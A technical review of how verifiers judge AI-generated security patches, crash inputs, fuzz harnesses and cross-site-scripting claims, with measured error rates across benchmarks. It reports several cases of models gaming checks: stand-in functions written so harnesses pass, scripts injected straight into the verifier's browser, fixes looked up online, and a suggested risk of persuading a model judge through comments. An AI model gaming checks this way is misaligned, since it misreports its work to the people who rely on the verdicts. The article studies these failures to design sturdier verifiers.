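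Yu and colleagues applied such tests to 2,952 patches that had passed the usual checks, and 1,250 of them (42.3%) failed. Often the input was nearly the same as before and only the assertion was stronger. Some of the tests require a particular error message or type of exception, so a few of the patches that failed may be sound but report an error differently. Yu and colleagues also compared the patches that passed with the developers' fixes by hand and found that about 74% were equivalent, while about 10% bypassed a check in some improvised way and were wrong.

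### The reference fix as a judge

When the reference fix defines correct behaviour, a patch can fail just because it behaves differently. For example, one sound repair may reject a damaged file while another recovers what it can. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a general software audit, describes a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. Reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In some such cases, nobody has specified the right result, or the reference fix introduced the difference by accident.

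The risk of rejecting a valid patch depends on what the check compares. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of 136 crashes, compares local variables and return values inside the program. Shen and colleagues compare only final outputs, because equivalent programs can have different internal states. When Meta reviewed 44 patches by hand, its comparison had accepted all five valid ones. That sample is small, and a check that wrongly rejected 40% of valid patches would still accept all five about 8% of the time. The comparison also accepted seven wrong patches, more than half of the 12 that passed. Meta suggests using its tooling as a reward for reinforcement learning, where both kinds of error would matter.

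The evidence for PatchBench's comparison is somewhat better. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison and found every one wrong. The review covered one agent, and the reviewers were judging their own check, but it gives no sign that the comparison often rejects correct alternative fixes.

A reference fix can also be too lenient. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, repaired a flaw that let an archive write files outside its extraction folder. Their fix required each file's path to begin with the folder's path. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, a file in the neighbouring folder /tmp/x/target_EVIL still passes, because its path begins with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later. PatchBench would leave out an input that exploited such a gap, since its crashing set contains only inputs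 that the reference fix handles. Curating the reference fixes by hand reduces this danger, but Shen and colleagues still found that about 7% of the accepted patches they reviewed from Codex and Atlantis left the root cause partly unfixed.

Iranmanesh and colleagues score a patch separately on attacks that the official fix blocks and on attacks that still work after it, so a patch can do better than the official fix. They wrote attacks of the second kind for 40 of the 101 flaws in their study. Neither score depends on the patch's text, so an unusual repair earns full credit if it blocks the attacks.

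### Memorised fixes

Reference fixes exist only for bugs that someone has already fixed, and a model may have seen the fix during training. Testing more inputs or comparing outputs would expose a shallow fix, such as the agent's check in mruby, but not a memorised copy of the developer's fix.

Shen and colleagues looked for copied patches in SEC-bench by scoring how similar each agent's patch was to the developers' patch. The score compares the structure of the nearby code and the edited lines, ignoring comments and the wording of messages. They counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75. Patches from three agents did so on 22.0%, 24.3% and 27.7% of tasks. In the image library OpenEXR, for example, Codex added the same guard as the developer in the same place, with a different error message.

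Without an agent's tools, the same three models exceeded the mark on only 11% of tasks on average, although the researchers had shown them the code that needed fixing. Shen and colleagues suggest that the wider context an agent gathers helps a model recall the old patch. That context could also help the model work out the right repair, and there may be only one natural way to write a missing bounds check. The 25% is therefore better read as the share of patches that could be copies.

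On PatchBench, between 0% and 1.4% of patches from the same three agent products exceeded the mark. The drop from SEC-bench is consistent with moving and rewriting the bugs having prevented recall, but PatchBench's bugs are also harder to locate. About 40% of the patches scored zero because the agent had edited an entirely different place from the reference fix. The drop therefore does not measure how many of the SEC-bench patches came from memory.

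## Training on crashes for one named bug or for every bug

Rewarding a model for crashing inputs instead of patches avoids most of these problems, because a repeatable crash proves that a bug exists. But even if every crash is real, a reward that treats all crashes alike is a poor way to teach bug finding, because a large C program has many bugs that a model can find, and some are far easier to find than others.

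Suppose a program has one easy bug and one hard bug, and a model trained with GRPO gets a reward of 1 for any crash and 0 otherwise. Of eight attempts, five crash the program through the easy bug, one crashes it through the hard bug, and two fail. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each crashing attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failing one about −1.73. Because all crashes get the same advantage, the easy bug receives five times as much total reinforcement as the hard one. Once all eight attempts use the easy bug, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that program.

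*Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk by David Brumley (2026), reports from practice that models that can earn a reward with any crash keep returning to the easiest bug and stop improving. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd, a security company that supplies other companies with training environments. The talk gives no measurements and Brumley has a commercial interest, but the arithmetic predicts the same result.

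Duplicates are common even without such a reward. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) let an agent search 431 open-source projects for any bug it could find. The agent caused 16 crashes, and the researchers confirmed by hand that these included eight distinct vulnerabilities.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results differ between a rule that accepts any crash and one that requires a particular bug. It tested six combinations of agent and model on 344 known bugs in the Linux kernel and the browser JavaScript engines V8 and SpiderMonkey. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 crashed V8 in 42 tasks but triggered the target bug in only 23 of them. Codex with GPT-5.5 crashed it in 58 tasks and triggered the target bug in 49. On V8, the any-crash rule therefore inflated the weaker agent's score more.

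### CyberGym's two-build check

One remedy is to name a bug and reward only crashes caused by it. CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 1,507 tasks based on bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found and developers later fixed. In its main version, an agent receives the pre-fix source code and a short description of the bug. It can send inputs to a server, which runs the old program and returns the output. An input passes if it crashes the old build but not the fixed one. The reasoning is that such an input must trigger the bug that the patch removed.

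Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, rejected this check as a reward when it trained its MiMo-V2.6 models. *MiMo-V2.6* gives two reasons. If the patch is incomplete, a correct input may crash both builds and so fail the check. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the verdict.

Both errors occur. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran the model GLM-5.3 once on every task and then judged which bug each final input had triggered. They counted a passing input as correct if its error type and the top three project functions on its crash stack matched the original crash report. For nearly all the other crashes, they used a language model to compare the causes.

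| Final input | Named bug | Another bug | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes only the old build (passes) | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Crashes both builds (fails) | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |

By these verdicts, 6.9% of the passing inputs had triggered some other bug. The figures are estimates, since nobody has independently checked the verdicts.

One false positive occurred in HarfBuzz, a text layout library. The named bug is in code that reads a table specific to Apple's font format. GLM-5.3 submitted a font without that table, which crashed a different parser through an unchecked index. The input passed because the fixed build also contained a separate fix for that index. A model in training would earn the same undeserved reward every time it repeated the input.

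A false negative occurred in rawspeed, a library for camera images. The patch added a missing end-of-row check to the code for red and blue pixels, but not to the matching code for green pixels. GLM-5.3's input crashed the old build in the right place, but it was rejected because it also crashed the fixed build, apparently through the green branch. Ding and Wu audited the source code and judged that 217 of the fixed builds still contained at least part of the named bug. But most of the inputs that crashed both builds had triggered something other than the named bug, so rejecting such inputs was usually correct.

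*MiMo-V2.6* also argues that CyberGym's descriptions, which a language model wrote from developers' commit messages, are often too broad or wrong. The audit partly supports this. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both point to a different bug from the one in the crash report. In 14, only the description is misleading, and in 27 it is broad enough to fit another bug that remains in the fixed build. Together, these tasks make up about 10% of the benchmark. In the group of 110, 28 of the 70 passing inputs triggered another bug, perhaps because the agent followed the description.

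### Matching the sanitizer's report

MiMo's security training also uses bugs from OSS-Fuzz, but the verifier needs only the old build. It rewards a submitted input only if that input reproduces two facts from the original sanitizer report. The first is the type of error, such as a heap buffer overflow, an access beyond the end of a block of memory. The second is the topmost stack frame that belongs to the project, which identifies the project function that was running when the crash occurred.

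The task description comes from the same report and states the type and the function, so it specifies exactly what the model has to produce. A string comparison decides the verdict, which takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Xiaomi also lets the model run the compiled harness under a debugger, whereas CyberGym's agents have only the source code and the server's replies.

CyberGym requires an input that triggers bug B, while MiMo's verifier requires one that causes an error of type t in function f. A sanitizer report shows directly whether an input has caused such an error, so the verifier misjudges inputs only if the designer still cares about bug B.

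A correct input for bug B may crash in a different place from the original input, or with a different type of error. In a task from mruby, a small Ruby implementation, GLM-5.3's input crashed in a different function from the original. Ding and Wu traced both crashes to the same mistake: the program moved a block of memory while joining strings, but an outer function kept using the old address. In another task, the original input made the program run out of memory, while GLM-5.3's input triggered a report of a negative size. Both errors came from a missing check for negative lengths. MiMo's rule would reject GLM-5.3's input in both tasks.

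Of the 1,187 passing inputs that Ding and Wu credited with the right bug, 782 matched the original report in type and in the top three frames. The other 405, or 34%, did not match or had incomplete reports. MiMo's rule compares only one frame, so it would reject at most about a third of such inputs, and probably fewer. The share rejected in training should be smaller still, because Xiaomi tells the model where the crash must occur and GLM-5.3 had no such instruction.

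The rule can also accept the wrong bug. Suppose every parser in an image library calls a small function, read_u16, to read two bytes. A missing length check in any of the parsers can make read_u16 read past the end of the data, so a dozen different bugs produce the same error in the same function. MiMo's rule would accept an input that triggers any of them. Comparing three stack frames would distinguish many of these bugs by their callers, but would also reject more correct inputs.

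*CyberBinGym* (2026), which gives agents compiled programs without source code, accepts an input only if it triggers the expected sanitizer error in the old build and causes no failure in the fixed one. This excludes some inputs that trigger the wrong bug, but it again rejects correct inputs when the patch is incomplete. Magma, a collection of 138 bugs for testing fuzzers, has a condition for each bug that the program evaluates as it runs. This comes closest to checking for the bug itself, but each condition has to be written by hand, and *DIG* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in four of the 135 conditions examined.

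Accepting a neighbouring bug probably does little harm in training. The model still has to make the program reach the named function and cause the stated error there, which is most of the skill the task is meant to teach. It also cannot reuse one easy crash for every task on the same program, which an any-crash reward would allow.

### A model as judge

Xiaomi ruled out language models as judges of crashes because they gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. Brumley also rejects them, on the ground that models readily claim to have hacked a program when they have not. Lee and colleagues nevertheless got good results from a model judge, which reads the logs from three builds: the old one, the fixed one and the latest version of the software. They compared it with two fixed rules, using labels that people had checked:

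| Rule | Successes credited | Wrongly credited | Correct results refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash of the old build | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash of the old build, clean exit from the fixed one | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Model judge with three builds | 455 | 4 | 13 |

The two-build rule looks much worse here than in Ding and Wu's study, where it rejected only 20 correct inputs. One reason is that this version requires the fixed build to exit cleanly, so it also rejects an input if the fixed program stops with a harmless error code or the test equipment fails. A rule that checked for an actual sanitizer report would recover some of the 204. Incomplete patches are another reason. For CVE-2023-31436, a bug in the Linux kernel's network scheduler, an agent's input caused the expected error in the old kernel and the same type of error in the same function in the fixed one. Only the latest kernel handled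 the input cleanly.

Lee and colleagues tried rewarding any crash of the old build if either the fixed or the latest build ran cleanly, but they still credited 61 results wrongly. This rule can reward a crash caused by the wrong bug, because a later version of the software may have fixed that bug too.

The judge did well compared with any of these rules, with 13 refusals and four wrong credits, though the people who set the correct labels worked from its verdicts, which may have influenced them. This doesn't resolve Xiaomi's objection, because accuracy in a single pass doesn't show that the judge would repeat its verdicts. Training would also put the judge under pressure that a benchmark doesn't, because its prompt includes the source code of the submitted input. A model could learn to write comments that persuade the judge, which wouldn't work against a rule that compares strings.

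### Results of MiMo's training

Security tasks made up only 4% of MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning. The scores of the finished model were as follows, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison where *MiMo-V2.6* gives a figure:

| Benchmark | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (Xiaomi's own) | 0.0 | 80.2 | – |
| CyberGym (corrected by Xiaomi) | 40.0 | 94.0 | – |
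| SEC-bench Pro | 17.7 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

The model scores much higher than its predecessor, but Xiaomi changed much else between the two versions, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the crash reward. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym's faulty tasks with the method behind its reward, so the model's CyberGym score of 94.0 partly measures how well it meets the rule it was trained on, and isn't comparable with scores on the original benchmark. SEC-bench Pro is better evidence that the skill generalizes.

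The model was weaker at exploitation, which means turning a crash into control of the program. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can build a working exploit, and ExploitBench, which Brumley's talk presents, measures progress through 16 capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly above the Pro model, but only 25.3 on ExploitBench and 6.0 on ExploitGym. A reward based only on causing a crash does not distinguish between models with very different exploitation abilities.

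### What the name gives away

Brumley objects that naming a bug removes most of the search. The median project in CyberGym has about 387,000 lines of code in 1,117 files. If the task names the faulty function, a model can read that function in full and needs to reason much less about the rest of the program.

CyberGym's four difficulty levels give some support to this. Wang and colleagues' agent reproduced far fewer of the known bugs when they withheld the description, and many more when they added the crash stack or the patch. Without a description, the agent also found slightly more bugs that were still present in the fixed builds, so the description helped it find the intended bug but drew it away from others.

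A model that knows where a bug is may still be unable to trigger it. Bao and colleagues describe a division by zero in Poppler, a program that displays PDF files. The patch shows that the crash requires a width of exactly zero, but the code rounds every positive width up to at least 1. A crashing file therefore needs a number so small that the computer's arithmetic turns the width into zero, and it must also pass an earlier check that rejects transformations too close to singular. Their system, which starts from the patch, needed 12 rounds to construct such a file. The system triggered 80 of Magma's 138 bugs, more than any fuzzer or agent they compared it with, but failed on the other 58 despite having the patches.

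A model can also look up the answer to a historical bug. In earlier runs by Lee and colleagues, agents with internet access opened the developers' fix for one kernel bug and downloaded the original crashing program for another. Lee and colleagues then reran those agents' kernel tests offline.

Rewarding crashes from only one bug also makes rewards rare on hard tasks. *Mastermind* (2026), which trains a model to write strategies for CyberGym tasks, therefore gives partial credit on a scale from 0 to 7, where a crash from the wrong bug ranks below a full pass of the two-build check. The last step earns the most, which should keep the model aiming for the named bug. However, GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, so small rewards can have large effects. If two of eight attempts earn 0.1 for a wrong crash and the other six earn nothing, each wrong crash scores about +1.7, the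 same as if its reward had been 1. On tasks that the model never completes, partial credit for wrong crashes works much like rewarding any crash.

### Brumley's audit task

Brumley's alternative is to ask the model for every bug in the program, without saying how many there are. The model may submit any number of inputs, and the grader runs them all. The grader then groups the crashing inputs by backtrace, or crash stack, and treats each group as one bug. If a group matches no known bug, the grader adds it to the reference set, so the model gets credit for bugs the designer did not expect.

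Discoveries of unplanned bugs are hard to avoid, even in programs that experts have prepared for a contest. Brumley, whose team won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, says that DARPA spent $60 million designing that contest, yet half of its handmade programs contained unplanned bugs. In the later AI Cyber Challenge, 18 of the bugs that teams found were unplanned. Agents in the SEC-bench Pro tests found two unknown bugs in V8 while looking for known ones. Google paid $20,000 for one of them, which would have received no credit under a reward limited to the named bug.

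The audit score combines two measures:

Recall = distinct bugs found / bugs in the reference set

Precision = bugs found / inputs submitted

Recall rewards a model for going beyond the easiest bug, and precision penalizes it for submitting inputs that trigger no bug. Brumley says the two are multiplied but gives no complete reward formula, and the result depends on how the grader calculates precision. Suppose the designer knows only bug A, and a model submits two inputs that trigger A, one that triggers an unknown bug B, and one that does nothing. The reference set grows to A and B, so recall is 2/2. Precision is 2/4 if the grader counts distinct bugs, but 3/4 if it counts every input that causes a valid crash.

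The table compares this attempt with three others, all scored against the same reference set of A and B:

| Inputs submitted | Recall | Score, counting distinct bugs | Score, counting valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for A | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One for A, one for B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two for A, one for B, one invalid | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Twelve for A, one for B, one invalid | 1 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

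If the grader counts valid inputs, a model can lower its share of failures by submitting copies of an easy crash. Counting distinct bugs prevents this, but then the attempt with four inputs scores no better than one that stopped at the easiest bug, even though it found twice as many bugs. To encourage exploration, a designer would need to penalize duplicates and failures less.

The grader also has to use the same reference set for every attempt in a group. If it scored each attempt only against A and the bugs that attempt found, the model that submitted one input for A would have a recall of 1/1 and a perfect score, so finding B as well could not raise its score.

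A recall of 1 means only that the model found every bug that somebody has already demonstrated. Crashing inputs cannot prove that no other bugs remain, because that is a claim about every possible input. If a later attempt finds bug C, the recall of an earlier attempt that found A and B falls from 1 to 2/3, although its inputs haven't changed.

### Backtraces as a target for gaming

The audit task rewards each crash that looks new rather than every crash, so a model can raise its score by exploiting how crashes are grouped. Suppose bug A can crash the program with five different backtraces, and bug B with one. The grader counts six bugs. A model that submits the five versions of A has a recall of 5/6, perfect precision and a score of 0.83. A model that submits one input each for A and B has a recall of 2/6 and a score of 0.33, even though only this model found both bugs.

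Such variants are easy to find. For example, when a program fails to initialize memory, the sanitizer can report an error at any of the places that later use it. Ding and Wu found two such crashes, which occurred at different locations but came from the same allocation. PatchBench's fuzzers also found many new ways to trigger a single flaw, though some of these may share a backtrace.

The grader can also make the opposite error and treat two bugs as one because they crash in the same place. It then marks the input for the second bug as a duplicate, which lowers a score based on distinct bugs and discourages real discoveries. Comparing more of the backtrace reduces this error but splits more single bugs into several, as it did when the task named one bug. A mistaken match in that kind of task earns at most the reward for that task, but in an audit every mistaken split adds an apparent discovery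 to the model's score and lowers the recall of every attempt that lacks it.

In *GPTrace*, Herter and Açilan (2025) used a language model to turn several kinds of crash data into embeddings, then clustered the crashes by similarity. This produced better groups than methods that compare only stack traces. But they designed the method for crashes from fuzzers, which produce duplicates by accident. A reward for each new group would train a model to produce duplicates that look different.

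A trainer could instead fix bug A, run all the inputs again, and assume that any which no longer crash had depended on A. Semantic Crash Bucketing, which Ding and Wu mention, sorts crashes this way using approximate fixes. But if a patch blocks only one route to A, crashes by other routes will look like new bugs, and if it disables a whole feature, it will also hide any other bugs in that feature.

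## Real executions that reveal no vulnerability

A new, repeatable crash confirmed by a sanitizer is evidence of a bug only if the input belongs to D, the set of permitted inputs. A crash oracle detects the misbehaviour but usually doesn't check whether the input is permitted.

That was fairly safe in the contests and benchmarks described so far, because people wrote the fuzz harnesses in advance and the model supplied only the input. It is much less safe when a model also writes the harness or controls the system that runs the check. The studies in this section all evaluated agents built on existing models, and none used the verdicts to train a model.

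### Harnesses written by language models

A library's input is a sequence of function calls with their arguments. Here D is the set of sequences that the library's documentation permits. A harness H turns a byte string b into a sequence of calls H(b). A crash on b proves that the library has a bug only if H(b) ∈ D.

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video library libaom. A harness written by a language model used part of its input to choose between two picture formats, I420 and I444. Both formats store a picture as one brightness plane and two colour planes. In I420 each colour plane takes a quarter of the memory of the brightness plane, while in I444 all three are the same size. The harness always reserved only enough memory for I420. For a 16-by-16-pixel picture, that was 256 bytes for brightness and 64 for each colour plane, so when the format was I444,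 the encoder tried to read 256 bytes from a 64-byte block. AddressSanitizer correctly reported a read outside the block.

The crash report looks just like one for a real bug. The bad read happened five calls below the public function the harness called, in code that copies picture planes. The harness broke a rule stated in a header file on image layouts, but no function from that file appears on the crash stack. PromeFuzz, an earlier tool, used a language model to judge the crash from the stack and a summary of the documentation, and the model attributed the crash to the library.

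False crashes can easily outnumber real ones. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their tool, HarnessAgent, write harnesses for up to 300 functions in each of 11 C and C++ projects. They fuzzed each harness for an hour and found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. In the network library libpcap, they found nine false crashes and no real bugs. Some harnesses called internal functions before the library was in the state those functions require. Others freed memory the library still owned or passed the wrong buffer size.

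HarnessAgent accepts a harness only after it has run for 60 seconds without crashing. But a sound harness must satisfy H(b) ∈ D for every input b, and a minute of fuzzing covers only a small sample of inputs. If only an unusual input triggers the misuse, the crash will probably appear later, in the main fuzzing run, where it looks like a real bug. The filter can also discard a sound harness that finds an easy bug within the first minute.

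Models also gamed the acceptance checks of the earlier tools. When a model lacked information about a project, it sometimes wrote its own stand-in for the function under test, so that the harness compiled and ran without testing the real function. Given minimal context, DeepSeek V3.2 did this in 24 of its 61 accepted harnesses and GPT-5-Mini in 10 of 56. A crash in a stand-in occurs in code the model wrote, so HarnessAgent parses each harness and rejects it if it defines a function with the target's name.

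### Published error rates

Published false-positive rates for harness generators range from about 5% to more than 99%, partly because researchers count different things. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to 94% for earlier tools. The 94% figure is for NEXZZER, which does not use a language model. NEXZZER itself filtered out that share of its 7,291 crashes as misuse, so the figure measures how often the harnesses were at fault, not how many false reports reached developers.

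For PromptFuzz and PromeFuzz, which do use language models, Sheng and colleagues take rates of 13.6% and 10.3% from the tools' own papers. Yunlong Lyu and colleagues ran both tools again, along with a successor to PromeFuzz called ProteusFuzz, and manually checked the crashes that each tool had labelled as library bugs:

| Tool | Labelled as library bugs | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.4% |
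| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.1% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.3% |

The researchers who made the comparison also built FuzzAgent, so the results may be biased in its favor, although three of them had also worked on PromptFuzz. The libraries' developers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs reported for FuzzAgent, which gives that count outside support.

FuzzAgent's main advantage is that it examines the run. Of PromeFuzz's 315 false positives, 239 depended on facts that appear in neither the harness's source code nor the crash stack, such as the picture format in the libaom example. FuzzAgent repeats the crash in a debugger, reads the values, and looks for the rules that apply to them. This is easier than proving the harness sound, because FuzzAgent only has to establish that H(b) ∈ D for the one b that caused the crash.

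The tool still reported 20 false positives that its developers caught themselves. When they replayed those cases with a newer model, GLM-5.2, it corrected 14. But they didn't replay any real bugs, so the test doesn't show whether the newer model would have dismissed some of those too.

Seven of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom can also be reached through the library's own command-line programs, so the harness cannot have caused them.

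### Conditions on the harness's source code

Sheng and colleagues try to get the harness right before fuzzing begins. Their system, QuartetFuzz, accepts a harness only if it meets four conditions:

1. **Logic correctness.** Suppose that the library can execute the calls for each input without error in a fresh process. The harness must then also be able to run all the inputs one after another in a single process without a crash. If it can't, the fault lies in the harness, which may, for example, have kept data from an earlier input or failed to release memory.
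2. **API protocol compliance.** The harness must prepare for each library call, make it and clean up after it in a way that the library allows. This is the requirement that H(b) ∈ D.
3. **Security boundary respect.** If the harness causes a crash at some place in the library, then some harness that uses only public functions must be able to cause a crash at the same place.
4. **Entry point adequacy.** The functions that receive the fuzzer's bytes must lead to the code of interest and to operations that can corrupt memory. This condition prevents wasted effort more than false crashes.

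The third condition depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Public functions often check their arguments before passing them to internal ones. A harness that calls an internal function directly skips those checks, so it may cause a real crash using values that an attacker limited to the public functions could not deliver.

The first three conditions cover every possible input, and QuartetFuzz can only approximate them. It splits the first two into 16 smaller checks. An agent can test 12 of these by running inputs written to break its own harness, and it settles the other four by reading the code. For the third condition, QuartetFuzz looks for a chain of calls from a public function to the code under test. Such a chain is necessary but not sufficient, because a check along the way may block the dangerous values. If there is no chain, QuartetFuzz falls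 back on an internal function, so some of its harnesses may still cross the boundary. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations make their claims less certain.

In tests of QuartetFuzz on 23 projects, the new harnesses produced 81 crashes. The system attributed 44 of these to the harnesses, which it then repaired. The other 37, together with five bugs from later runs, led to 42 reports. Developers fixed or confirmed 29 of them and rejected two. The stated false-positive rate of 4.8% counts the 11 unanswered reports as correct. Among the 31 answered reports, the rate was 6.5%.

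QuartetFuzz intercepted 58 harness-caused crashes in all. The other 14 came from an audit of 586 existing harnesses, which experienced developers had written and Google's servers had run for years. The audit found 53 violations of the first two conditions, and developers confirmed 45 of them, so human authors make these mistakes too.

A harness that misuses a library can hide real bugs as well as report false ones. One harness for the cryptography library OpenSSL made its calls in the wrong order. After the system corrected the order, the harness triggered an out-of-bounds read that had been possible for more than 25 years. A crash oracle using the old harness would have given no reward to a model that found the right input.

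People sometimes disagree about what belongs in the set D. After their own review, Yunlong Lyu and colleagues dropped six more candidates because the libraries' developers objected. Three were behaviour that the developers expected under unwritten rules, two were weaknesses that they didn't plan to fix in the current release, and one was another harness error. Reward designers need to decide in advance whether easily triggered events, such as failed assertions and exhausted memory, belong in D. For example, the developers of the video library libvpx closed a report of exhausted memory because the format permits pictures of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels.

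### Scripts that run in a browser

Similar problems arise with flaws that do not cause crashes. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to send a script to another user, whose browser runs it as if it were part of the site. The script can act with that user's access. An automatic check can open the page in a real browser and detect whether the script runs, which seems as conclusive as a sanitizer report.

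Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the source code of 27 web applications, a working copy of each, and administrator access. When success meant only that a script ran in the browser, the agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. The false successes were of three kinds:

- The agent had changed the application or its stored data, using access that an outside attacker would not have.
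- The agent had put the script into the verifier's browser itself, without going through the application.
- The script had reached the browser through the application, but the wrong person had supplied it or received it. For instance, many applications let administrators add scripts to pages on purpose, and a user who can attack only their own browser threatens nobody else.

Muxi Lyu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although the model was not being trained on a reward. The agent was trying to pass a check within a single task, and the access it had for finding flaws also let it pass the check without finding one.

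### Replay in a fresh copy with fixed roles

RECEIPT, the verifier they built in response, uses two copies of each application. The agent can act freely in one copy, but nothing it does there counts as evidence. The agent submits a script for the attacker, a web address for the victim to open, and a list of actions for the victim to take. The verifier then restores the second copy to a clean state and replays the attack there.

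The attacker's script may contain any code, but it runs on a separate machine that can reach the application only through ordinary web requests. The victim's actions come from a short list, such as clicking, filling in a field and scrolling, so the agent cannot use them to insert a script. The verifier sets both roles beforehand, based on the project's security documentation. It logs the victim in itself and changes the passwords of accounts with more privileges than the attacker's, so passwords the agent learned earlier no longer work. The attacker can still gain privileges during the replay, but only through a flaw in the application. The injected script must also send back, from the victim's browser, a random code that the verifier generated for that attempt.

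These rules do for web applications what a fixed, sound harness does for a library. RECEIPT doesn't have to judge whether the agent cheated, because the replay removes the access that the agent would need for any of the three kinds of false success. To measure the effect of each rule, Muxi Lyu and colleagues added them one at a time:

| Check | Claims accepted | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
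| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A script must run in the browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| Also: replay in a fresh copy | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| Also: limits on what attacker and victim can do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Also: fixed roles | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The browser check doubled the number of real findings and raised the number of false ones from 6 to 101. When the agent judged its own work, it often saw its script in the text of a page, assumed it had run, and stopped searching. The browser check ruled out that mistake but not the three kinds of false success.

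The number of real findings kept rising as the rules became stricter, which could not happen if each rule only filtered the same claims. The agent started over under each rule and received feedback on rejected attempts, so it probably went back to look for a real finding after a false one was rejected. The counts are small, so the difference between 13 and 14 means little.

The full system confirmed 30 vulnerabilities in the latest releases of 50 applications, with a budget of $20 per application. Twenty-four were new, and six were known but unrepaired. Developers have acknowledged 12 of the new ones. When the same agent judged its own work on the same applications, it reported 27 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. Three conventional scanners, which test a website from outside without its source code, produced 32 candidates, none of them real.

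One of the new flaws was in Docmost, a program for shared wikis. Users can attach SVG images, which can contain scripts. Another part of the program was meant to display only safe types of image but could be made to display these attachments too. A script running inside an SVG file isn't evidence of a vulnerability by itself, because the format allows scripts. RECEIPT's replay showed that an ordinary user could upload such a file and that the script then ran in the browser of a visitor who opened a link. Docmost's developers have fixed the flaw.

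### The price of stricter conditions

Muxi Lyu and colleagues also tested RECEIPT on 45 older application versions with known flaws, all disclosed after the model's training data ended. It recovered the known flaw in 16 of them (36%), found only a different real flaw in six, and found nothing in 23. They attribute the misses to the agent, which either did not notice the faulty code or could not construct an attack that the verifier accepted. They don't separate these two cases, and the second could include working attacks that broke one of the replay's rules.

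Some real flaws fall outside those rules. The attacker's script has to create everything the attack needs through web requests, so the replay will miss a flaw that appears only after an administrator enables an optional feature, unless the feature is already enabled in the clean copy. An attack by a dishonest administrator also fails if the declared attacker is an ordinary user. QuartetFuzz's third condition can also miss real flaws, because it treats a faulty internal function as harmless until a new public function exposes it.

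Let D₁ be a set of permitted inputs and D₂ a larger set that contains it. Any input in D₁ that makes the program misbehave is also in D₂, so a bug under the narrow definition is also a bug under the wide one, but the converse need not hold. The implication runs the other way for correctness, since a program that is correct on all of D₂ is also correct on all of D₁. Narrowing the permitted inputs therefore makes a reward for finding bugs harder to earn and a reward for writing correct programs easier to earn. If a bug-finding reward permits only inputs in D₁, flaws triggered only by inputs outside D₁ become systematic false negatives.

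RECEIPT recorded no false positives, but the people who checked its findings used the same declared roles as the verifier. The result therefore shows that the verifier enforces the threat model, not that the threat model is right. If the project trusts the declared attacker to write scripts, RECEIPT will accept a false claim. The right choice of attacker also differs between projects. In two of the published findings the attacker is an administrator, and the developers of both applications accepted the reports.

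A designer can reduce the loss by attaching the threat model to the verdict. *ACaM* (2026), which analyses security weaknesses in AI agents, evaluates its findings under two threat models. In the first, the attacker can use only public channels such as prompts and uploaded files. In the second, the attacker can also write data on the same machine but cannot change the code directly. An attack that needs this write access is a false positive under the first model but a real finding under the second. RECEIPT likewise labels each confirmed finding with the roles involved, so a trainer could replay one attack under several pairs of roles and set a different reward for each.

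## Test suites that accept wrong patches

Xiaomi trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on reinforcement learning tasks that were 68% coding and 4% security. With a mix like that, wrong verdicts from test suites affect much more of the training than wrong verdicts from crash oracles. Repairing security flaws, where replaying a crash and running a few tests lets many bad patches through, is a small part of this coding work.

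Coding tasks usually come from the history of open-source projects. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection, has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. A model gets an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code from before the developers addressed it. It writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The others pass both before and after the developers' fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that a test's change from failing to passing shows only that the test can distinguish two versions of the program. The test may cover only one example of what the issue asks for.

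### Comparing patches with the reference fix

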